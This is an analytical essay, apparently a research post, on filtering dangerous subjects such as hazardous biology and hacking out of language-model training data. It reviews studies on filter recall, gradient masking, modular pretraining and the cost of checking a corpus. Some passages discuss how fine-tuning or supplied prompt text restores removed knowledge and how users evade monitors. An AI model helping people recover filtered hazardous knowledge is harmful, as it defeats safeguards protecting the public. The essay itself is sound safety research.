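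According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the Reuters story, Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the resulting model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

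This is a weak result, although hacking may be especially hard to filter because much of it is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents, as some hazardous biology does. The Kimi figures are therefore better evidence about filtering hacking than about filtering biology.

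Another reader thought the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise their filtering tend to publish weak models. O'Brien replied that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable, going by benchmarks. The reader doubted this and expected the published version to be less capable than the one Moonshot had demonstrated. A less capable version would be less dangerous, but it wouldn't make filtering more effective. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering but gave no new evidence.

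Readers of the original announcement had also worried that a clever model could work out the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. One of them suggested that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent. Neither LittleLearner nor Talkie worked out much beyond what it was trained on, but both were far worse at reasoning than the best models of 2026, so their results don't settle whether a model that can do original research could recover the missing knowledge.

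O'Brien's prediction is better supported for text in the prompt than for fine-tuning. His filtered models could already use a supplied abstract, and more capable models can use longer and harder texts. For fine-tuning, the prediction depends on whether larger models will learn a missing field from much less text, and the direct evidence comes from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's filters worked better on larger models, but they write that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through or from a few examples in the prompt.

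### Open-weight and hosted models

These weaknesses matter most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it on anything and put any text in the prompt without the developer knowing. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so users can only send it prompts unless the developer also offers fine-tuning. A developer that does can inspect the training data first.

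Having to put the missing text in the prompt can even be an advantage when the developer hosts the model. A user who wants help with a filtered subject has to supply the material or have the model search for it, and the developer can monitor both. Rathi and Radford add that an advanced model would have to reason at length about a subject it wasn't trained on. That reasoning gives a monitoring program much more to examine than a short answer from memory would.

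Filtering may also make it easier to teach a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After the same refusal training, the model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. To refuse, it only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. A model trained on data with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

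A developer that hosts its models can give users different levels of access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted researchers connect a filtered model to a restricted library on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Models relearn a field easily, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would save this developer money, because it could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the text it had left out instead of starting from the beginning.

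Monitoring programs make mistakes, and users find ways around them. When that happens with a hosted model, filtering still limits what the model can reveal from memory, and the developer can fix the monitor afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so the filtering has to withstand both the fine-tuning methods that exist at release and any more data-efficient ones that researchers discover later.

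## What slips past a filter when the model needs less text

Even if users supply no text, the text a filter misses may be enough to teach a model the field, and a model that needs less text could learn it from fewer misses. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, filtering removed more of what a model would otherwise have learned when the model was larger. But those experiments compare filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size, so they don't show that a large filtered model would know too little to be dangerous. Another approach steers what the model learns from missed text into parameters that the developer later deletes. This makes misses much less harmful, though researchers have tested it only on small models.

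### How much a filter can miss

If *U* is the number of tokens on the unwanted field and *R* is the filter's recall, the residue is (1 − *R*) × *U* tokens. Filtering still works as long as the residue is smaller than *n*, the number of tokens a model needs to learn the field, so *R* has to be higher than 1 − *n*/*U*.

Suppose a corpus contains 500 million tokens on the unwanted field. The table shows how the recall a filter needs rises as *n* falls, at 250,000 tokens per book. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *n* for a dangerous field.

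| Tokens the model needs | Length in books | Recall must exceed | The filter can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 200 | 90% | 1 token in 10 |
| 5 million | 20 | 99% | 1 token in 100 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 99.9% | 1 token in 1,000 |
| 250,000 | 1 | 99.95% | 1 token in 2,000 |

With each tenfold gain in data efficiency, the filter can miss only a tenth as much text. By the Chinchilla law, an infinitely large model would need 7 to 8.5 times less text, which would raise the required recall from 90% to almost 99%. A filter with 98% recall, like the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, would leave 10 million tokens, which is too few for a model that needs 50 million but twice the amount needed by a model that can learn from 5 million.

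The tokens a filter misses also aren't equally useful. Some are duplicates, so 10 million tokens might be a hundred copies of the same 100,000. Others are scattered fragments, such as one sentence in a news report, which explain little by themselves, although GPT-2's basic French shows that fragments can add up. Some skills can't be learned from any amount of text, so better sample efficiency makes no difference to them. For example, a person who has read every paper on a laboratory technique may still fail at it for lack of practice.

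A filter's misses can also cluster. O'Brien and colleagues' filter passes any document containing fewer than two of about 6,000 listed terms, so a document without those terms gets through, and so does every copy of it. If a filter with 99% recall misses text at random, the model trains on 1% of the text on each topic. But a filter with the same recall could instead miss everything on one topic in a hundred, and the model would then train on all the text on that topic.

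### Evidence for a threshold

The calculation also assumes that a model learns almost nothing about a field until it has seen enough text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found such a threshold for simple facts. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters remembered almost none of the facts when the biographies made up 25% of its training text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A larger model, trained on four times as many biographies, remembered almost none of the facts at 30% but about 80% of them at 40%.

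More training hardly helped below the threshold. With the share at 20%, the small model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole corpus, so a small model does best by using its parameters for whatever lowers that average most. A rare fact isn't worth storing until the model has spare capacity or the fact appears more often.

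This complicates the table above in two ways. First, learning in these experiments depended on the biographies' share of the corpus, so a model should learn less from a given number of missed tokens if the corpus is larger. Second, the share needed fell as models grew, following a power law in model size. With the share held fixed, models above a critical size suddenly remembered most of the biographies. A filter could therefore leave too little text for a small model to learn from but enough for a large one, as the textbook argument predicts.

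Models also learned more when the researchers kept a random selection of the biographies and repeated those more often. This makes clustered misses more worrying than random ones, because if the filter misses a topic completely, the facts in it are still repeated as often as before.

The experiments differ greatly from filtering a real corpus. A model can't work out invented birth dates from anything else it knows, whereas much of a science follows from neighbouring science. The shares tested were also far larger than the 0.005% that 500 million tokens would make up in a corpus of 10 trillion. But the largest current models have thousands of times as many parameters as those in the main experiments, so their thresholds would be much lower.

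### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford measured how well filtering works at different model sizes. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, treating medicine as the field to remove and biology as a neighbouring field to keep.

Their data show why filtering whole documents leaves so much medical text behind. By their classifier's count, 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, but the document filter flagged only 18%. It therefore missed medical text in more than half of all documents. It also removed a lot of harmless text, because only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

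Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents, since "virus" may refer to a computer virus. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal signals into features people can name, and chose 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. Labelling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels.

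They report the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, calculated as follows:

1. Train a model on filtered text and measure its loss on medical articles.
2. From the losses of unfiltered models of different sizes, work out how little computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.
3. Divide the computation used for the filtered model by this smaller amount.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30. Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder produced one of more than 7,000.

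These numbers measure computation, and the corresponding differences in text are smaller. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, so a 7,000-fold cut in computation means about 84 times fewer parameters and 84 times fewer tokens. The filtered model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, trained on about 430 million tokens. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters. The 7,000-fold figure seems to rely on extending the curve for unfiltered models, because the smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters.

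The effect was also large on other tests. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model's answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

In smaller models, filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it started only after the first 40% of training.

### Why the slowdown grows with size

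The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. Rathi and Radford explain this by the slopes of the two loss curves. If *C* is the computation used for training, the losses on medical text are roughly

unfiltered loss = *a* × *C*^−α

filtered loss = *b* × *C*^−γ

where γ is smaller than α, because the filtered model's medical loss falls more slowly. Setting the losses equal gives

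slowdown = (*b*/*a*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − γ/α)

The exponent of *C* is positive whenever γ is smaller than α, so the slowdown keeps growing as long as the two curves hold. Suppose α is 0.05 and γ is 0.025 (invented values). With a hundred times as much computation, the slowdown would be ten times larger, but the filtered model's medical loss would be 11% lower. Judged by the slowdown, the filter would look more effective even though the model had become better at predicting medical text.

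### Modular pretraining

Experiments on a different method, modular pretraining, extended the trend to larger models. In this method, a developer adds a small set of parameters for each sensitive subject and can switch that set off after training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with ordinary data filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

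The training text was mostly web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each added an amount equal to 0.25% of this general text. The filtered models were trained on the virology text but not on the other three topics.

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size needed to reach the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference, and a ratio of 0.5 means the unfiltered model reached that loss halfway through training. As models grew, the ratio stayed close to 1 for general text and virology but fell for the three removed subjects.

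The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, so they learn little from nuclear physics papers that they couldn't learn from other text. Larger models have already learned those features and start to learn the physics itself, which they can't do if the papers are filtered out.

They also tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge of the removed subjects, and larger models recovered less. But they used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, while the amount of text removed grew with the model. Half a million tokens is about 22% of the text on each removed subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. The researchers acknowledge that the larger models' weaker recovery is partly a result of this design. It doesn't mean larger models need more text to reach a given level of skill.

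In this experiment, the researchers knew which collection each document came from, so they could remove the papers with almost perfect recall. Any remaining text on the removed subjects was in the general collection. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a model can learn from neighbouring subjects, but it provides little evidence about whether a larger model would learn more from the text a filter misses.

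### Better filtering and better learners

Larger models need less text, and filtering also works better on them. These findings are compatible because a model that learns more from each page gains from every page it reads, and the unfiltered model reads far more pages on the subject. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen while both improve. In a summary of their work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

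The threshold calculation shows how a gap could widen and then close. Suppose 500 million tokens of text cover a field and the filter leaves 10 million of them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a model learns in proportion to the text it reads until it has mastered the field.

| Tokens needed to master the field | Unfiltered model learns | Filtered model learns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 10% | 0.2% | 9.8 points |
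| 500 million | 100% | 2% | 98 points |
| 50 million | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | none |

Filtering appears to get much stronger between the first two rows. After that, the unfiltered model has nothing left to learn about the field, so further gains in efficiency help only the filtered model. The filtered model learns more from each row to the next, including between the first two, where the gap between the models widens.

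The experiments so far probably fall in the early part of this table, because their unfiltered models were small and still had a lot to learn. A widening gap at that stage fits both the textbook argument and the more optimistic view, and doesn't rule out the later reversal that Rathi and Radford warn about.

Their experiments also changed the amount of training text along with model size. The largest model trained on about 30 times as much text as the smallest, so it also saw about 30 times as many tokens that the same classifier had missed. A direct test would train models of different sizes on the same missed text and compare their absolute ability in the field. Gu and colleagues came closest to this by holding the share of biographies fixed, and found that larger models learned facts that smaller ones didn't.

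Nobody yet knows how efficiently a model would have to learn before the text a filter misses starts to undermine the filtering. Casper and colleagues report mixed results from filtering so far. Removing whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce durable safeguards, but removing narrower scientific topics hasn't. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it's hard to tell whether such failures come from text the filter missed or from something else.

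### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of filtering mistakes by randomly flipping some of their classifier's token labels between medical and harmless. Their best classifier already got 11% of tokens wrong, judged against the labels from the sparse autoencoder. Flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first few extra mistakes did the most damage.

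The 1.8-billion-parameter model did badly on medical exams even though the classifier was far from perfect. The document statistics suggest that at least 9% of the model's 36 billion training tokens were medical. If the classifier missed 11% of those, about 360 million medical tokens got through, as much text as 1,400 books. This estimate is rough, and many of the missed tokens were probably borderline cases or isolated words. But it suggests that a filter can miss a lot of scattered medical text without a model of this size becoming competent at medicine.

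Developers can make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all the unwanted text along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. More aggressive filtering made models of a given size worse at everything. With enough scale, though, it also brought models closer to the goal of poor medical ability and good general ability, because larger models could learn harmless subjects from the remaining text.

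Better sample efficiency also helps the developer. If a model needs only half as much text to learn chemistry, the developer can remove more borderline chemistry text and the model will still learn the subject. The textbook argument accounts only for what the model gains from text the filter misses.

However, flipping labels at random is a mild test, because real classifiers make systematic mistakes. In Anthropic's 2025 filtering study, for example, Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents about weapons, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones, and tested several classifiers on these. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

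Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried combining it with the smaller model in a two-step filter. The language model they trained on the filtered text did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the ones they had generated. Adding a list of hazardous names to the smaller model didn't consistently help either, so they used the smaller model alone.

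That filter did no significant harm to general abilities, but the model kept two-thirds of its small margin over guessing. The study can't show whether the remaining margin came from documents the filter missed or from ordinary science that helps with the same questions. Catching more of the missed documents would solve only the first problem.

The study also shows that a developer can't rely on a test set alone to measure a filter's recall. Very high recall is hard to confirm even with realistic examples. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one unwanted document in 2,000, a developer would have to test it on about 6,000 known unwanted documents without a miss. Those documents would have to represent everything in the corpus, including other languages and unusual formats.

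### Steering missed text into parameters that can be deleted

A developer can limit what the model learns from text that gets past the filter, instead of trying to catch everything. Shilov and colleagues do this with a method they call Selective Gradient Masking. The training algorithm uses a gradient to adjust each parameter, and masking sets that gradient to zero so that the parameter doesn't change.

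The developer first reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. In the largest model tested, this was one in 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in another part of each layer. Training then depends on how confident the classifier is:

- **Text that is clearly on the unwanted subject** updates only the reserved parameters.
- **Text that is clearly harmless** updates only the other parameters. The reserved ones are off, so the model learns to work without them.
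- **Everything else**, including any unwanted text that the classifier missed, updates the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method helps with missed text because the reserved parameters come to specialise in the unwanted subject. When the model later trains on an unlabelled passage on that subject, these parameters respond most strongly and so receive most of the update. The researchers confirmed that such passages mainly changed the reserved parameters.

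To measure how much knowledge of an unwanted subject still leaked into the rest of the model, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The missed text therefore had 0.7% of the effect it would have had with data filtering.

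If *λ* is this leakage rate, the amount of missed text that counts falls to

*λ* × (1 − *R*) × *U*

In the example with 500 million tokens on the unwanted field, a filter must catch 99.95% of them to stop a model that could learn from a single book. If the leakage rate is 0.7%, catching about 93% would be enough. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Spanish is unusually easy to filter out because most of its words differ from English ones. Hazardous biology shares nearly all of its vocabulary with harmless biology, so more of it would probably get past a filter.

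A second experiment was closer to that situation. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Each article had only one topic label, so some biology remained in articles about other subjects. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would have needed to match each result. A higher number means worse performance, which is the aim for biology.

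| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, and it harmed knowledge of related subjects less than the strict filter did. Measured in training computation, it slowed the learning of biology by a factor of about 100, compared with about 25 for the strict filter and 20 for the weak one. Its effect on general knowledge was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because they spent the saved computation on more general articles.

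The method did not make the model harder to fine-tune than strict filtering did. Models trained either way needed about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model. The method therefore mainly helps with text that the filter misses.

Modular pretraining works in a similar way. Roland and colleagues tested it in a model with 800 million parameters by removing half the labels, so about 20 million tokens on each sensitive subject counted as general text. The compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 with modular pretraining and 0.85 with data filtering, so a filter that missed half the text was almost useless. Here too the labels were missing at random, and the researchers leave systematic labelling errors to future work.

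The 0.60 also shows how much can still get through. It means the model did as well on subjects it was not supposed to know as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

Both methods also give the developer a second version of the model for trusted users, with the sensitive parameters left in. This version worked poorly with the standard form of gradient masking. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had learned biology so inefficiently that an ordinary model could match it with 85% less computation. A looser form of masking lowered that figure to 30%, but deletion then removed less of the model's biology knowledge. Modular pretraining handled the trade-off better, because its models performed close to the unfiltered one on any subject whose parameters were switched on.

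Gradient masking has the strongest results against missed text, but only in models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. The researchers judged it by loss, because models that small can't answer questions about dangerous subjects well enough for a useful test. Modular pretraining has worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the tests above 800 million used complete labels. Neither group has shown that its method contains the effects of missed text in a model large enough to be dangerous.

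## Whether models that need less data could train on fully checked corpora

Data-efficient models could also make filtering easier, even though they are a threat to it in the textbook argument. If a model needed only 200 million tokens, its developer could choose a small corpus and check all of it, instead of searching trillions of tokens for hazardous material. A language model could do the checking for a few thousand dollars. But developers of general-purpose models would have little reason to stop at a small corpus, because a model that learns more from each page also gains more from a larger collection.

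A filter misses less text in a smaller corpus. If data efficiency improves tenfold and the developer also shrinks the corpus tenfold, the filter misses a tenth as much text, which offsets the model's greater ability to learn from it. For example, if one token in 10,000 is about the unwanted field, a corpus of 200 million tokens contains 20,000 such tokens before any filtering, less than a tenth of a book. The danger comes from training an efficient model on the whole web, because it can learn more from the text the filter misses.

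### What checking would cost

*LittleLearner* estimates the cost of having a language model read a whole corpus. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge the school level of pages in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by majority vote over several prompts. At $0.0066 a sample, labelling all 6.95 billion samples would have cost about $46 million. The researchers labelled only a subset and used it to train cheaper classifiers.

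The figure of 6.95 billion samples doesn't match the published size of the corpus. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives the size as 1.3 trillion tokens in its documentation, *FineWeb-Edu*. LanceDB's *FineWeb-Edu*, which describes a reformatted copy, lists just over 1.5 billion passages, or about 870 tokens per passage. Hugging Face also released a less selective version with 5.4 trillion tokens. Divided into 6.95 billion samples, that version would have a similar average of about 780 tokens per sample. The $46 million therefore probably refers to the larger version, which makes the price about $8.50 per million tokens. If it refers to the smaller version, the price is about $35 per million.

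The table uses both prices. It also shows how long one person would take to read each corpus at 250 words a minute.

| Corpus | Labelling by a language model | Reading by a person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | $850,000–3.5 million | 5 million hours |
| 1 billion tokens | $8,500–35,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 200 million tokens | $1,700–7,100 | 10,000 hours |

Five people could read the smallest corpus in a year of full-time work. Paying specialists $100 an hour to do this would cost $1 million. Reading the largest would take 2,500 people a full year, so only a machine could check it.

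These prices are for judging school level. Recognising hazardous biology might require a more expensive model, and the model would make some mistakes however small the corpus was.

The small classifiers that developers use for large corpora are far cheaper. Hugging Face used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 500,000 pages, then trained a small model to predict the scores. The small model processed 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. That would cost about $12,000 at the roughly $2 an hour that Q Labs paid for its first Slowrun baseline, compared with at least $127 million to label the same text with Gemini.

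The small model was much less reliable, though, scoring 0.82 out of 1 for precision and recall combined. More labels may not fix this. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a 24-trillion-token collection, used a small classifier trained on labels from a model 64 times its size. Training the classifier on 82 billion tokens instead of 12 billion did not improve its agreement with other annotators. The main advantage of a small corpus is that the developer can run the best available checker on every page.

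Carefully checking a corpus can cost more than training a model on it. LittleLearner's pretraining took 100 hours on eight chips, or about $4,000 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. Having Gemini label all 88 billion tokens of the training corpus would have cost at least $750,000.

### What strict selection throws away

The LittleLearner team tested its filter on 460 passages from textbooks and recommended school reading. The filter rejected every passage that was too advanced, but also about 65% of those suitable for primary school. The researchers accepted this loss because they wanted a sharp limit on what the model could learn.

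To end up with 100 billion tokens after rejecting 65% of suitable text, a developer would have to start with 286 billion, which would cost $2.4–10 million to label. For a final corpus of 200 million tokens, labeling would cost $4,900–20,000. Both estimates exclude the cost of labeling unsuitable text, which the developer would also have to pay.

Money is therefore a smaller problem than the kind of text the filter removes. The suitable passages it rejected had a median length of 205 words, compared with 115 for those it kept, and had longer sentences, so the model lost the most demanding part of what it was allowed to read. An equally strict filter for hazardous biology would probably remove much of the advanced but harmless biology that scientists want a model to know.

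Selecting for one quality can also weaken abilities that seem unrelated. Hugging Face scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and kept those that scored at least 3, which removed 92% of the original collection. A higher threshold improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

### How much text a broad model would need

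A person can be useful after encountering 200 million tokens of language partly because employers hire different people for different jobs. A company usually sells one model to everyone, so the model's training corpus has to cover far more subjects. LittleLearner's weakness at later-grade mathematics shows that a narrow corpus can limit what a model is able to do.

But checking a broad corpus might still be affordable if models learned as efficiently as people. Suppose a model needed 200 million tokens for each of 1,000 specialisms, with no overlap. That would be 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen 3's corpus, and Gemini could label them for $1.7–7.1 million. This allowance is generous, since specialists share most of their language and general knowledge.

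A developer could also train a model mainly to reason and let it look up facts. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes something close to this, since its model would know few facts. But a model that is good at using reference books could also use one that contains hazardous information.

### Whether selection pays

Even if a small corpus were enough, developers might get a better model from a larger one. Two studies provide evidence on this, but both concern quality filters, which remove material such as spam and gibberish, and neither tested the removal of hazardous subjects. A well-written virology paper would pass a quality filter and then make up a larger share of the corpus. If a filter removes 92% of a collection but none of its virology, virology's share becomes 12.5 times as large.

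*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to selection. It compared RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered collection of web text, with the tenth of it that a classifier rated most highly. Models trained on ten passes through the selected tenth had better average scores on 22 tests than models trained on one pass through the whole collection. Both methods processed the same number of tokens, and the result held at several computing budgets.

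Repeating the selected text worked only with stronger weight decay. After ten passes, a model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice that amount. It would have scored 0.550 with enough selected text to avoid repetition. When there was too little selected text for the size of the model, repeating it was worse than a single pass through RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect that a developer with plenty of computation but very little text would do better to repeat the larger collection a few times.

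Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) investigated that situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes for as many passes over the data as seemed useful. Most of the filters helped a tiny model with 15 million parameters. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss, even though the researchers measured loss on much cleaner text.

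They also made the text worse by adding pages with the words in random order. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when there were eight times as many shuffled pages as ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that shuffled text still contains some information. For example, "France" and "Paris" still appear on the same page.

However, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a RefinedWeb-style selection only at about 10^30 operations, 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they give for the largest training runs. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 operations by 2030. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, because their largest experiments used 10 billion tokens.

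The two studies are compatible. When computation is limited, training on a poor page takes time away from a better one. When it is plentiful, the model can learn what the better pages teach and still get something from the rest. Other results with limited computation favour selection. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion selected tokens did better on eight tests than models trained on a random sample. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final score of one trained on a rival collection while using almost ten times fewer tokens.

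Yet the selected collections are still far too large for people to check. The collection that Fang and colleagues repeated contains 3.8 trillion tokens in its full version, and labeling them with Gemini would cost $32–134 million. A much smaller set of excellent text may not be the best choice either. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* finds that when a classifier picks out web pages resembling a small, high-quality set, training on those pages can work better than training on the set itself.

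Better sample efficiency could make developers even less willing to discard text. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models, trained for longer, gained more from low-quality pages, and a more efficient learner might too. A developer who chose a small checked corpus would then fall behind rivals who applied the same learning method to everything they could collect.

Removing one hazardous subject sacrifices much less than quality filtering does, so the evidence against quality filtering does not count against hazard filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' filter did no visible harm to general abilities. Developers will most likely keep large corpora and remove particular subjects from them, which is the situation the textbook argument describes.

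### Errors in a small corpus

A model that can learn a fact from a single page can learn a falsehood the same way. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful than gibberish, because their wording gives a model no sign that they are wrong. A model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages say so.

In a large corpus, correct statements usually outnumber false ones. In one study, researchers took exam questions on four subjects, searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords, and had a language model judge whether each page supported the right answer. For medical genetics questions, they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting ones. The other three subjects had even fewer contradicting pages per supporting page.

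They also propose a simple theory of when filtering helps. Suppose a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant statements in the training text. Filtering then reduces the loss on the correct answer by

−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*)

Here *p* is the share of statements that are correct before filtering, *f* is the share of false statements that the filter keeps, and *t* is the share of true statements that it keeps. Filtering helps only if it removes false statements at a higher rate than true ones (*f* < *t*). For medical genetics, *p* is about 0.92, so even a filter that removed every false statement and kept some true ones would reduce the loss by only 0.08.

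If a small corpus mentions a fact only once, *p* is either 1 or 0, and there are no other statements to outweigh an error. The developer would therefore have to check the corpus for accuracy as well as for hazards, and checking accuracy takes more expertise. Including several independent accounts of each important fact would help, but would make the corpus larger.

### Where a small checked corpus would be enough

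A small checked corpus suits models built for narrow tasks. A reading tutor for young children needs simple language and a known range of subjects, and its developer has good reason to check every page. A program that sorts insurance claims or extracts dates from contracts could also be trained without most of the web. Such a corpus also helps researchers who study how models learn, because they know exactly what text the model was trained on.

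With current methods, even these models would need more than 200 million tokens to be fluent and reliable. LittleLearner answers simple questions after training on 88 billion tokens, so the 100-billion-token row of the table is the realistic one for now. The smaller amounts would require learning methods that nobody has developed yet.

General assistants and research models need too much breadth for this approach unless sample efficiency improves enormously. Their developers could still check the riskiest part of a large corpus carefully. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged about 8% of documents. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 1.3 trillion tokens, and having Gemini read them all would cost $11–45 million. This check would keep much of the harmless biology that a cruder filter discards. However, documents without the listed keywords would still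 get through, and users could supply the missing text.
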